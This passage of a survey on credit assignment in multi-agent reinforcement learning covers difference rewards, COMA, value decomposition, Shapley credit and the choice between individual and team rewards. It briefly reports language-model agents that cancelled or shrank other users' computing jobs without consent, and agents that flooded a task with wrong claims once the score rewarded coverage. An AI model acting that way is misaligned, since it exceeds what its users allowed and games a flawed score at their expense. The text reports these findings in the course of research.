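When agent $i$ switches actions, $b$ stays the same, so $g_i$ changes by exactly as much as $G$ does. The signal is therefore factored whatever $b$ is, and the designer can choose $b$ to remove noise. A natural choice is the reward the group would have received without agent $i$:

$$D_i = G(\text{all}) - G(\text{without } i).$$

The difference reward is the global reward $G$ minus the value $G$ would have without agent $i$. Anything in $G$ that agent $i$ doesn't affect appears in both terms and cancels. Wolpert and Tumer call it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film about a man who sees what the world would be like if he had never been born.

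For example, suppose a team of three robots scores one point for each site that at least one of them is watching. Robots A and B are watching site 1, and C is watching site 2.

| Signal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Global reward | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A's difference reward is 0 because the other two agents would still cover both sites without it. C's is 1 because no other agent is watching site 2. Of the three signals, only the difference reward gives A a reason to move and C a reason to stay, based on this round alone. A's individual reward would be 1 at any site. The global reward would rise to 3 if A moved to an unwatched site 3 and the others stayed, but the current reward of 2 doesn't show A that its position adds no coverage.

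The difference reward also works better when several robots move at once. If A moves to site 3 just as C moves to site 1, the group still watches two sites, so the global reward stays at 2 and A gets no credit for a good move. But A's difference reward rises from 0 to 1, because without A the group would watch only site 1.

However, each robot's difference reward measures only the effect of its own choice. If A and B both respond to their zeros by moving to site 3, they get zeros again and leave site 1 unwatched.

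The calculation also requires the value of $G$ in a situation that didn't happen, which is a problem if an agent can't observe the whole system. Agogino and Tumer consider a version that leaves out whatever the agent can't observe. This version is usually even easier to learn from, but it is no longer factored, so the agent may raise its own signal while lowering the true global reward.

### Choosing a night at the bar

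Wolpert and Tumer tested these ideas on a version of the El Farol bar problem, which the economist Brian Arthur made famous. Each week, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to go to a bar. A night with $x$ guests is worth

$$\alpha\, x\, e^{-x/6},$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight given to that night. The value is highest with six guests and falls as the bar gets more crowded. The global reward is the total for the week.

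Putting six agents on each of the seven nights would take only 42 of the 168 agents, so most are surplus. When all nights have equal weight, the best arrangement is to put six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the remaining night. In another version, one night has a weight of 7 and the others have a weight of 0.

The experiment compared three signals. The first split each night's value equally among its guests, the second gave every agent the global reward, and the third gave each agent its difference reward, which is the night's value minus what it would have been with one guest fewer. Each agent estimated the reward for each night, updated the estimate for the night it had just attended, and increasingly favoured the nights with the highest estimates. Wolpert and Tumer used the same learning settings for all three signals and averaged the results over 50 runs.

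Both the global reward and the difference reward led the agents to the best arrangement, but the global reward was much slower. It took 1,250 weeks when only one night counted, five times as long as the difference reward, and 6,500 weeks when all seven counted, more than 30 times as long.

Equal sharing did badly in both versions and got worse as the agents learned. In the version with one valuable night, the seventh agent to attend lowers that night's total value by about 0.19 but still receives a share of about 2.18, whereas the difference reward would give that agent about −0.19. Under equal sharing, every other night gives no reward, so agents keep coming until the valuable night is worth almost nothing.

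The bar problem is an easy case for the difference reward, because the formula for $G$ is known and one agent's choice doesn't directly change another's. The global reward also reached the best arrangement, so the experiment shows only that the difference reward gets there faster.

Wolpert and Tumer also built a harder case in which the difference reward can fail. Some agents are leaders, and each leader has two followers who must attend on the same night as the leader. Suppose a leader and its followers together earn 1 on night 1 and 0 on night 0, and the formula for $G$ assigns 2 to the impossible arrangement with the leader on night 0 and the followers on night 1. If the calculation removes the leader by resetting its choice to night 0 but leaves its followers on night 1, the leader's signal for choosing night 1 is $1 - 2 = -1$. Its signal for night 0 is 0, so it wrongly learns to choose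 night 0. Resetting the followers as well gives the correct signal for night 1, $1 - 0 = 1$.

The agents' performance got steadily worse under reward formulas designed to cause this error. Wolpert and Tumer then added a program that looked for agents whose attendance was correlated and reset them together, and performance quickly rose to the optimum. A difference reward therefore works well only if it accurately estimates what would have happened otherwise.

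### Comparing an agent with its usual behaviour

It isn't always clear what it would mean for an agent to be absent. A designer can substitute a default action, but a car on a motorway has no obvious one. In 2001, Wolpert and Tumer proposed comparing the agent's action with its own average behaviour instead. If $\pi_i(b)$ is the probability that agent $i$ takes action $b$, this "aristocrat utility" is

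$$G(a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_b \pi_i(b)\, G(b, a_{-i}).$$

Suppose robot A picks each of the three sites with equal probability while B stays at site 1 and C at site 2. The global reward would be 2, 2 or 3, for an average of 7/3. Subtracting this average gives A a signal of −1/3 at site 1 or 2 and +2/3 at site 3. The gap between these values is 1, the same as under the global reward.

This formula looks only at the immediate reward. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, applies the same idea to long-term value by replacing $G$ with a Q-value for everyone's actions together:

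$$A_i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_b \pi_i(b \mid h_i)\, Q(s, (b, a_{-i})).$$

Here $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed so far. During training, a central network called a critic estimates $Q$ using information about the whole system. After training, each agent acts on its own observations.

COMA belongs to a family called policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. After an action, the method changes the policy's parameters in the direction that makes the action more likely, by an amount proportional to the signal that followed. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Difference rewards policy gradients*, proved that subtracting a baseline in this way doesn't bias the learning. The heart of the proof is that probabilities always add up to 1. If the baseline $b$ doesn't depend on the agent's action, its average effect on the update is

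$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a)\, b = b\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The average update is therefore the same as under the global reward, but individual updates can be much less noisy. Li and colleagues add that a poor baseline can make updates noisier than using no baseline at all.

Castellini and colleagues also criticised COMA's critic because its training targets depend partly on its own estimates, which keep changing. They instead trained a network to predict the immediate global reward, which is an ordinary regression problem, and calculated difference rewards from its predictions. They report that their approach can significantly outperform other policy gradient methods, particularly with more agents. However, the network still has to cover every combination of actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents.

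### Dividing the value of a joint action

Another approach is to break the group's Q-value into parts. Russell and Zimdars's arbitrator started with agents that had separate rewards and added up their Q-values. Value Decomposition Networks (VDN), which Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017, work the other way round. Only the global reward is available, and training looks for individual values that add up to the group's value:

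$$Q_{\text{tot}}(s,a) = \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i).$$

QMIX, from Rashid and colleagues, allows more complicated combinations, provided that raising one agent's value never lowers the total:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0.$$

With either method, each agent can choose the action that maximizes its own value function, and the resulting joint action maximizes $Q_{\text{tot}}$, so the agents don't need to search through every combination of actions.

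*Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Swamy et al., 2024) describes these restrictions as assumptions of additivity and monotonicity. Even simple tasks can violate them. Suppose robots A and B each choose one of two sites, and they score 2 if they split up but 1 if they go to the same site. If the values were additive, the two arrangements with the robots together would have the same total value as the two with them apart, but the totals are 2 and 4. QMIX can't represent this task exactly either, because it has to rank A's two sites in the same order wherever B goes. An additive method and QMIX could both still learn a good fixed plan, such as always sending A to site 1 and B to site 2.

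The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the global reward itself. It imagines the agents joining the group one at a time, measures how much each adds on joining, and averages over every possible order. If $v(S)$ is what a subgroup $S$ would earn and $n$ is the number of agents, agent $i$'s share is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

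In the example with three robots, whichever of A and B joins first gets the point for site 1, so each gets 1/2 on average, and C gets 1. These shares add up to the global reward of 2, while the difference rewards add up to only 1. The main practical drawback is that an exact calculation needs the value of all $2^n$ subgroups.

A fair division of the global reward doesn't always create good incentives. In the bar problem, guests on the same night are interchangeable and don't affect other nights, so each guest's Shapley value is an equal share of that night's value. This signal performed worst in Wolpert and Tumer's experiment.

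### Dividing a reward over time as well

Many tasks have a reward only at the end, such as a goal in football, so the agents need to know when the useful actions happened as well as who took them. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, divide the final reward $R(\tau)$ for an episode $\tau$ over both time steps and agents:

$$r_{i,t} = w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t}\; w^{\text{time}}_t\; R(\tau).$$

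The time weights add up to 1 over the episode, and the agent weights add up to 1 at each step. If an episode earns 10, a step with a weight of 0.2 accounts for 2 of it, and an agent with a weight of 0.5 at that step receives 1. A neural network learns from past episodes to predict this division, taking into account how each episode ended.

In tests on three football scenarios and three simulated battles, TAR² achieved higher returns than the other redistribution methods. The performance of one of those methods, which split the reward equally across agents and time steps, levelled off early.

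The paper also presents a proof that TAR² preserves the optimal policies of the original task. The proof relies on a well-known result about potential-based shaping, in which a designer assigns each state a potential $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. With $\gamma = 1$, the added terms cancel except for the difference between the last potential and the first, so an agent gains no extra reward by looping back to the same state. The result requires the potential to depend only on the state.

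The potential in the TAR² proof doesn't meet that condition. It is the return of the whole episode multiplied by the share the agent has built up so far, so it depends on events that haven't happened yet. As a result, when the agent's share is added to the original team reward, as in the proof, the agent can receive more in an episode that is worse for the team. For example, if one episode earns the team 10 and gives the agent a 10% share, the agent receives a total of 11. If another earns 9 and gives the agent a 90% share, the agent receives 17.1.

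The agents' shares add up to the team's return, so their total still ranks episodes correctly. But each agent learns from its own reward, so this doesn't fix the proof. A second proof, that TAR² leaves the direction of each agent's learning unchanged, has a similar gap. It multiplies the return by a factor between 0 and 1 that can differ between episodes, then treats that factor as a constant. TAR² has encouraging experimental results, but the guarantee doesn't hold as stated.

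### Teams of language models

Several papers from 2026 apply these ideas to teams of language models that train together. The models pass text to one another and receive a single shared reward at the end, such as for a correct answer. Designers can often change something and run the team again to see what would have happened otherwise.

Li and colleagues give the Thinker the team's reward minus the reward the Solver gets when it answers alone. If the Solver would have been right anyway, the Thinker gets no credit. Compared with a shared reward, this raised accuracy on the MATH500 test by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points across four base models. On AMC23, a much smaller test, three models gained 10 to 15 points and the fourth lost 12.5. With a different learning algorithm, one model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. The method also used more computation than the shared reward, so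 the evidence for it is modest.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, object that removing an agent, such as the Thinker, estimates the value of having that agent at all, not the value of the particular message it wrote. Their method, C3, returns to the point just before a message, samples several alternative messages from the same agent, and lets the rest of the team finish from each one. A message's credit is its average reward minus the average for the other messages. If four messages earn average rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the first gets a credit of $1 - 1/3 = 2/3$.

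C3's estimates were much more accurate than those of a learned critic. Chen and colleagues built a reference ranking of messages by continuing the run to the end 16 times from each one. C3's ranking, based on four runs per message, correlated at 0.69 with the reference, compared with 0.29 for the critic's. Two separate references correlated at only 0.73 with each other, so C3 had little room to do better. A pair of agents trained with C3 scored 8.28 points higher on MATH500 than a pair trained with MAGRPO, the stronger of the existing methods in the comparison. C3 needs a complete record of everything that affects the rest of the run, which is realistic for agents that only exchange text but not for robots in the physical world.

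Running the team again can be slow if each reward takes a long time to compute. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, avoid this for teams that act in a fixed order. They take a batch of completed runs and fit a simple model that treats the team's reward as a sum of one term per agent. They then sample how later agents would respond to different actions by an earlier one, and use the model to estimate the rewards. An agent gets credit for its own term and for the changes it causes in later agents' terms. On science questions, COSAC lost 17% less reward during training than the best alternative without a critic. On Python coding, it lost 61% less than a shared reward. The basic model makes the same additive assumption as VDN, but they also tried a version with terms for pairs of agents.

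*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) and *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) both use Shapley values to train language-model agents. The second paper compares them directly with individual and global rewards. Its agents searched software documentation for pairs of passages that contradicted each other. The researchers had planted the contradictions, so they could check every claim. Precision is the percentage of claimed pairs that were correct, and F1 combines precision with the percentage of planted contradictions that the group found. The table shows results on new documents after 40 training steps.

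| Training signal | Precision, 4 agents | F1, 4 agents | Precision, 8 agents | F1, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3 | 10.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 |
| Individual reward | 12.2 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| Global reward | 15.3 | 10.9 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| Shapley credit | 58.4 | 15.9 | 49.7 | 20.1 |

Training with the individual reward more than doubled an agent's F1 when it worked alone, but groups of these agents made so many wrong claims that they did worse than untrained groups. The global reward had a different weakness, because it could reward an agent that made only wrong claims. In one run that He and colleagues describe, such an agent received 0.25, the same as the two agents that had found real contradictions. Under Shapley credit it received about −0.19.

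This is fairly direct evidence that a global reward works better when each agent's signal reflects its contribution, but it comes from one task, one small model and two random seeds. With eight agents, the improvement in F1 over no training was only 0.6 points. The Shapley signal also included some of the plain team reward, and the comparison did not include a difference reward.

### The global reward has to be right

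All these methods assume that the global reward $G$ they are given is correct. The difference reward subtracts one value of $G$ from another, COMA and VDN estimate its long-term value, and Shapley credit divides it among the agents. None of them can detect a mistake in $G$. A factored signal will lead each agent to exploit the mistake, because anything the agent does that raises the faulty score also raises its own signal.

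He and colleagues' experiments include an example. The results above come from training on F1, which penalises wrong claims. Suppose the group has made $r$ claims, $h$ of them correct, and there are $t$ contradictions to find. F1 is $2h/(r+t)$, so another claim with probability $q$ of being correct raises the expected score only if

$$\frac{2(h+q)}{r+t+1} > \frac{2h}{r+t}, \quad\text{which means}\quad q > \frac{h}{r+t} = \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

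In another test, He and colleagues combined Shapley credit with a coverage score, which made any claim with some chance of being correct worth making. The number of claims per run rose from 2.1 to 17.7, and precision fell from 33% to 12%. With Shapley credit and F1, precision had risen to 58%.

Wolpert and Tumer acknowledge this dependence. They note that a national economy has no global reward of its own, so an observer has to define one. They suggest average gross domestic product as one possibility, but their mathematics would apply equally well to any other measure.

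## The case for individual rewards

The methods above start with one reward for the whole group and work out each agent's contribution to it. Advocates of individual rewards point out that a designer can often measure each agent's contribution directly. Freed and colleagues give the example of vehicle routing, where the natural reward for a vehicle is the rate at which it delivers goods. Similarly, a router can measure the traffic on its own links without waiting for reports from the rest of the network.

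Individual rewards can also be easier to write. Humphrys needed a seven-term formula to score the house robot, but he could reward each of the eight agents that shared its body based on only one condition.

When agents have separate bodies, an individual reward is also less noisy than a global one. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) notes that the less other agents affect an agent's reward, the more easily that agent can identify which of its actions earned it. The agent's learning problem is more stable too, because changes in the other agents' behaviour have less effect on its reward.

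### How many trials a group needs

*On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell and Ng, 2005) proves a lower bound on the number of trials a learner needs if it sees only the global reward. In the paper's hard case, each of $n$ agents chooses between two actions in each trial. One action earns the agent 1 and the other earns 0, and the right action can differ from agent to agent. The global reward is the average of the agents' individual rewards.

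That average can take only $n+1$ values. After $m$ trials, the learner has seen one of at most $(n+1)^m$ possible sequences of rewards, so it can end up with at most that many different policies. Now suppose a coin flip decides which action is right for each agent. Any given policy will get about half of them right, and the chance that it gets at least 90% right is no more than $e^{-0.32n}$. The chance that even one of the learner's possible policies does that well is therefore at most

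$$(n+1)^m\, e^{-0.32n}.$$

This stays below 1/4 unless

$$m \ge \frac{0.32\,n + \ln(1/4)}{\ln(n+1)}.$$

With fewer trials than that, the learner fails to get close to the best policy for at least one assignment of right actions. The required number of trials grows almost in proportion to the number of agents.

Bagnell and Ng give the example of 100,000 traffic lights with one trial a day, and suggest that learning from a global reward might take on the order of 100,000 days. The bound itself is about 2,800 days, and the obvious method of changing one light at a time would take 100,001, but even 2,800 days is far too long. With individual rewards, the same problem takes a single trial, because each agent tries an action, keeps it if it earned 1, and switches if it earned 0.

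Real rewards are noisy, so one trial is rarely enough, but the number still grows slowly. Suppose each agent has to estimate the average reward of an action to within 0.1, and the designer wants a 95% chance that all $n$ estimates are that accurate. By a standard inequality, $c$ samples per agent are enough if

$$2n\, e^{-2c\,(0.1)^2} \le 0.05.$$

$c$ is about 415 for 100 agents and about 760 for 100,000 agents. The agents all collect their samples at the same time, so a thousand times as many agents need less than twice as many trials. Bagnell and Ng proved a similar logarithmic result for problems that last many steps.

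That result assumes that each agent's next state depends directly on only a few neighbours, that the learner knows which ones they are, and that the agents explore every local situation often enough. The number of trials needed can rise steeply with the size of the largest neighbourhood, so the result is of little use if every agent affects every other.

The learner in the theorem uses the individual rewards to estimate how the whole system works, then calculates the policy with the highest average reward for the group. This is a strong argument for recording each agent's reward separately, but it doesn't show that each agent should maximise its own reward.

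In one of Bagnell and Ng's experiments, agents learned only from rewards in their own neighbourhood. The experiment simulated a ring of computers in which a failed machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail, and the agents had to choose which machines to reboot. Agents with neighbourhood rewards needed about the same number of examples at every network size, up to more than 100 agents. With the global reward, the number rose roughly in proportion to the size of the network. Bagnell and Ng caution that learning from neighbourhood rewards isn't guaranteed to find the best policy for the group.

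Recent evidence on noise is mixed. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) reports that drones learned faster and performed better with individual rewards than with a shared one. It attributes the gap to the difficulty of telling which drones earned the shared reward as their number grows. The gap was smaller when rewards were easy to obtain.

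However, *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites results on StarCraft battles in which agents that learned from the team reward alone matched methods with elaborate credit assignment. Those agents all shared one policy network, which may explain their success. Agents that share a network pool their experience, whereas in Bagnell and Ng's hard case, what one agent learns is useless to the others. Bagnell and Ng's bound describes the worst case, and many tasks are easier.

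### Ignoring rewards an agent can't affect

Freed and colleagues' method, partial reward decoupling, uses individual rewards to reduce noise while keeping the group's total as the goal. In a policy gradient method, agent $i$'s update for the group total contains one term for each agent's rewards:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s) \sum_j \big(Q_j(s,a) - b_{ij}\big)\Big].$$

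Here $\theta_i$ is the parameters of agent $i$'s policy, $Q_j$ is agent $j$'s expected future reward, and $b_{ij}$ is a baseline that doesn't depend on agent $i$'s action. If that action has no effect on agent $j$'s future rewards, $Q_j$ doesn't depend on it either. The $Q_j$ term then averages to zero, for the same reason a baseline does, and adds only noise, so partial reward decoupling drops it.

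The agents whose rewards remain in the sum form agent $i$'s relevant set, which can change from moment to moment. Two cars on a collision course belong in each other's relevant sets, but a car on the other side of town doesn't belong in either until it comes near.

The agents have to estimate these sets. A critic network learns to predict each agent's future reward from the agents' observations and actions, and assigns each agent a weight in the prediction. If agent $i$ gets a weight of no more than 0.01 in the prediction for agent $j$, the method drops agent $j$'s rewards from agent $i$'s update. The threshold starts at zero and rises over the first 15,000 episodes to give the critic time to learn. A low weight doesn't prove that an agent has no effect, so the practical method lacks the exact method's guarantee.

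Freed and colleagues tested partial reward decoupling on 30 agents grouped in pairs, where each agent received a reward when its partner moved closer to the partner's goal. Agents that maximised their own rewards made almost no progress, because their actions did not affect those rewards. Agents that maximised the group total did learn, but each agent's update included the rewards of all 30 agents, and it could influence only one of them. Agents trained with partial reward decoupling learned faster and reached a higher reward, and late in training the variance of their updates was more than ten times lower.

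### What an individual reward leaves out

The main objection to purely individual rewards is that agents will ignore any effect on others that their own reward doesn't measure, which economists call an externality. In another of Freed and colleagues' experiments, eight agents had to cross a square without colliding. When the agents that collided received the penalty, agents that maximised their own rewards learned fastest at first, although their performance later collapsed. When all the other agents received the penalty instead, agents that maximised their own rewards learned a poor policy.

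The designer can also divide credit in a way that misses useful work. *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (2026) compares a shared reward with one that splits the team's reward according to the damage each agent inflicts. Under that split, an agent that only healed its teammates would earn nothing.

The routing experiments of Mao and colleagues give a more detailed example. They tested the two local rewards mentioned earlier, "direct", which is based on the links attached to a router, and "basin", which is based on all the links its traffic can reach. They also added each local reward to the global one, with a weight that either stayed at 1 or shrank during training. The table below shows how many of ten runs converged, followed by the average load on the busiest link, where lower is better.

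| Reward | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 3 runs, 76.7% | 3 runs, 73.3% | 1 run, 80% |
| Direct | 5 runs, 80% | 4 runs, 72.5% | 3 runs, 75% |
| Basin | 5 runs, 74% | 5 runs, 62% | 2 runs, 70% |
| Global + direct | 6 runs, 76.7% | 5 runs, 64% | 5 runs, 72% |
| Global + basin | 8 runs, 75% | 9 runs, 67.8% | 3 runs, 73.3% |
| Global + shrinking direct | 7 runs, 70% | 7 runs, 67.1% | 6 runs, 73.3% |
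| Global + shrinking basin | 9 runs, 72.9% | 9 runs, 72.5% | 5 runs, 65% |

Mao and colleagues attribute the global reward's weakness to lazy agents and the local rewards' weakness to selfish ones. They didn't measure laziness or selfishness, though, and their observations of the failed runs suggest a simpler problem with the direct reward. In the small network, one router sends traffic through a neighbour that doesn't learn. In most failed runs, the busiest or least busy link was one of the two beyond that neighbour. The router's traffic affected those links, but its reward didn't include them.

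The basin reward, which includes them, did about as well as the sum of the global and direct rewards on the small and medium networks. A broader individual reward can therefore fix some of the harm without a global term.

Mixing rewards mostly helped convergence. A difference between 3 and 5 runs out of ten could easily be chance, but the increase from 3 to 9 on the medium network is less likely to be. The results for link load are less clear, since the lowest load on that network came from the basin reward alone.

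Shrinking the weight lets agents start with an easier signal and end close to the true objective. But it also makes the rewards in their stored experience outdated, and the results were sensitive to how fast the weight shrank and how much experience the agents stored. Mao and colleagues therefore recommend the constant mixture, though they describe all these experiments as preliminary.

### Apples and a polluted river

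In a social dilemma, each agent can gain by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. The two robots that chose whether to help each other faced a single-step dilemma. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) studied longer dilemmas with agents that learn in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*.

In one task, agents pick apples for a reward of 1 each. Apples regrow faster when more are left in the patch, and a patch that loses its last apple never recovers. A single agent learned to leave enough apples for the patch to regrow, and so did groups of two to four. Groups of five to seven quickly stripped the patches, and the harvest collapsed. A single agent collected more than all seven together. An agent that picks an apple gets the whole reward, while slower regrowth leaves fewer apples for everyone, so the incentive to overpick grows with the size of the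 group.

Willis and colleagues then made the agents exchange part of their rewards. Each agent keeps a fraction $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other $n-1$ agents, so it learns from

$$r_i' = s\, r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j.$$

This reward is purely individual when $s = 1$ and global when $s = 1/n$, in which case every agent receives the group's average.

Agents can often cooperate when $s$ is still well above that value. Suppose ten players can each put a dollar into a pot that triples the money and divides it equally. Each contributed dollar pays every player 30 cents, so a selfish player keeps the dollar. Under reward exchange, a dollar kept is worth $s$ to the player, while a dollar contributed is still worth 0.30 because everyone's reward rises by the same amount. The player contributes whenever $s$ is below 0.3, whereas a global reward would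 require $s = 0.1$.

The apple-pickers had a similar threshold. Willis and colleagues started from the selfish policies and lowered $s$ in stages. The average harvest was 295 at $s = 0.33$ and 540 at $s = 0.29$, and lowering $s$ further did not increase it. With seven agents, a global reward corresponds to $s = 0.14$, so each agent could keep about twice that share of its own reward.

In another task, Clean Up, apples grow only if agents spend time cleaning a river. The selfish agents cleaned it at the start, left to pick apples, and came back only when the apples ran out. In one recorded run after reward exchange, one agent cleaned full-time. It picked no apples, and its reward came only from its share of the others' rewards.

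*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader comparison across nine environments. It varies how much an agent gains from another agent's reward relative to its own, from 0 (individual) to 1 (global). The table shows the average return in four of them.

| Environment | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Apple-picking in an open field | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
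| Mining, where gold requires teamwork | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Giving tokens that gain value | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

Individual rewards gave the lowest return in all nine environments. The global reward gave the highest return in five, and a mixture did in the other four. The mixture's lead was often small, but in Clean Up the half-and-half mixture gave almost twice the return of the global reward. Both research groups suggest that some self-interest makes it easier for agents to learn which of their actions led to reward, but neither tested that explanation separately.

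This is strong evidence that purely individual rewards fail in social dilemmas. It is little guide to how often they fail elsewhere, because Guo and colleagues chose environments that contain a dilemma. Willis and colleagues also tested a mushroom-gathering task that looked like a dilemma but wasn't one. Eating a mushroom made more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent did best by eating mushrooms that benefited everyone. Reward exchange slightly reduced the group's total reward in this task.

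### One assistant for each user

Similar conflicts now arise when people's language-model assistants have to share a budget or calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served all users with teams of agents that each served one user. The study used existing models and gave the agents their users' requests as instructions. It did not train them on individual or group rewards, so its results are direct evidence about individual goals but only indirect evidence about individual rewards.

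They built four settings:

- 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- Four programmers want to merge code changes before a deadline, but can't test them all in time.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a clinic whose calendar is already full.
- Groups of 4 to 16 people place a joint food order or make a joint booking.

The table compares the coordinator with teams whose agents could message one another. The figures for the budget and the code changes are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic figures show how often an urgent patient got a timely appointment and the displaced patient got a new one.

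| Setting | Claude Opus 5, coordinator | Claude Opus 5, team | Claude Sonnet 5, coordinator | Claude Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code changes | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the group orders, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

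Selfishness explains only part of this, because many agents in the computing task did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models were more aggressive, and cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a group score can reward conduct that the users would object to.

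Several fixes worked without merging the agents into one. When the Opus 5 agents knew how the release manager prioritized the code changes, they achieved about 97% of the best value, more than the coordinator did. In the clinic, the Opus 5 team's success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with instructions not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending a call.

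In the group orders, someone had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but the request was in that agent's context at checkout in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns honoured the request, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule.

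A coordinator sees every request and also has a duty to everyone, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of separate goals. The fixes suggest that missing priorities and unread messages caused much of the gap. Training agents on individual rewards wouldn't fix either problem, but neither would a global reward if the agents still couldn't see what the others needed.

### Keeping both rewards

Many designers respond to these problems by keeping the individual rewards and adding a group term, most simply through a weighted sum. *AssemblyGrid v1* (2026), a benchmark for teams of assembly robots, uses two learning methods, out of three, that add to the team reward an individual credit for supporting other robots, multiplied by 0.05. OpenAI also set a mixing weight by hand for OpenAI Five, its team of agents for the video game Dota 2.

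In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward*, Sheikh and Bölöni (2020) argue that a weighted sum of the individual and global rewards makes learning unstable, because the agents swing between the two objectives. They simulated four bodyguards protecting a VIP in a crowd. The global reward measures how well the group shields the VIP, and each bodyguard also loses a point whenever it is too close to the VIP or too far away.

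Their method, DE-MADDPG, trains separate critics for the two rewards. A global critic sees what all the bodyguards observe and do, and predicts the global reward. Each bodyguard also has a local critic that sees only its own observations and action, and predicts its individual reward. Both critics estimate how a small change in the action would affect their reward, and the bodyguard's policy moves in the direction given by the sum:

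$$\nabla_{a_i} Q^{\text{global}}(s, a_1, \dots, a_n) + \nabla_{a_i} Q_i^{\text{local}}(o_i, a_i).$$

In a simulation of bodyguards in a shopping mall, the average global reward was −7.59 with MADDPG, an existing method with one critic per agent. Using separate critics for individual and global rewards raised it to −6.27 and cut the penalty for keeping the wrong distance from −1.44 to −0.30. Adding a more cautious global critic and replaying informative experiences more often raised the average global reward to −4.87. Separate critics therefore account for about half of the total gain over MADDPG, which had neither of the other two improvements.

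Sheikh and Bölöni's method still has a mixing weight, fixed at one to one when the two gradients are added, although they present its removal as an advantage. If a designer multiplied the individual reward by 10, the local gradient would be ten times as large, and the bodyguards would learn to put more weight on their distance and less on protection. Separate critics can make each reward easier to predict, but the designer still has to choose how much a badly placed bodyguard matters compared with a threat to the VIP.

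Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use individual rewards only as a temporary guide. Their method, IRAT, is for tasks where the goal is to maximize the team reward, but agents receive it too rarely to learn from it at first. Each agent has two policies. The individual policy acts in the environment and learns from frequent individual rewards, while the team policy learns from the team reward using the same experience. After training, the agent uses only the team policy.

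Each policy also pays a penalty for differing from the other:

$$\text{individual: } J_{\text{ind}} - \alpha\, \text{KL}(\hat\pi, \pi), \qquad \text{team: } J_{\text{team}} - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi, \hat\pi).$$

Here $\pi$ is the individual policy, $\hat\pi$ is the team policy, and KL measures how far apart their action probabilities are. Early in training, $\beta$ is high and $\alpha$ is low, so the team policy copies the basic skills of the individual one. Later, $\beta$ falls and $\alpha$ rises, which moves the individual policy towards behaviour that earns team reward. A further constraint limits the individual policy's updates when the two policies differ too much.

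One test of IRAT shows why the influence of individual rewards has to change during training. Three agents must reach a small landmark at the same moment to win the team reward. Their individual rewards encourage them to approach it and to avoid collisions, but the agents are wider than the landmark, so they can't win without colliding. The individual rewards therefore help early in training but hinder the agents later. IRAT earned much more team reward than any of the alternatives, which included training on the sum of the two rewards and switching from one to the other halfway through.

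In a simulated football game with five players a side, IRAT averaged 6 goals per evaluation game within 5 million training steps, while the other methods took at least 20 million. Agents trained only on individual rewards improved quickly at first, but scored fewer goals after about 15 million steps as they found better ways to earn those rewards. Agents trained only on the team reward eventually matched IRAT, so the individual rewards mainly sped up training.

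IRAT has no fixed trade-off between the two rewards, because the team reward alone defines success. That makes it a poor fit for the bodyguards, whose designer wants them to keep their distance as well as protect the VIP. IRAT's user must still choose how quickly $\alpha$ rises and $\beta$ falls, and how much the policies may disagree. The individual rewards also need weights. For the football players, Wang and colleagues wrote separate rewards and penalties for position, shooting, passing and possession, and had to choose a weight for each.

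## Adjusting agents by watching them

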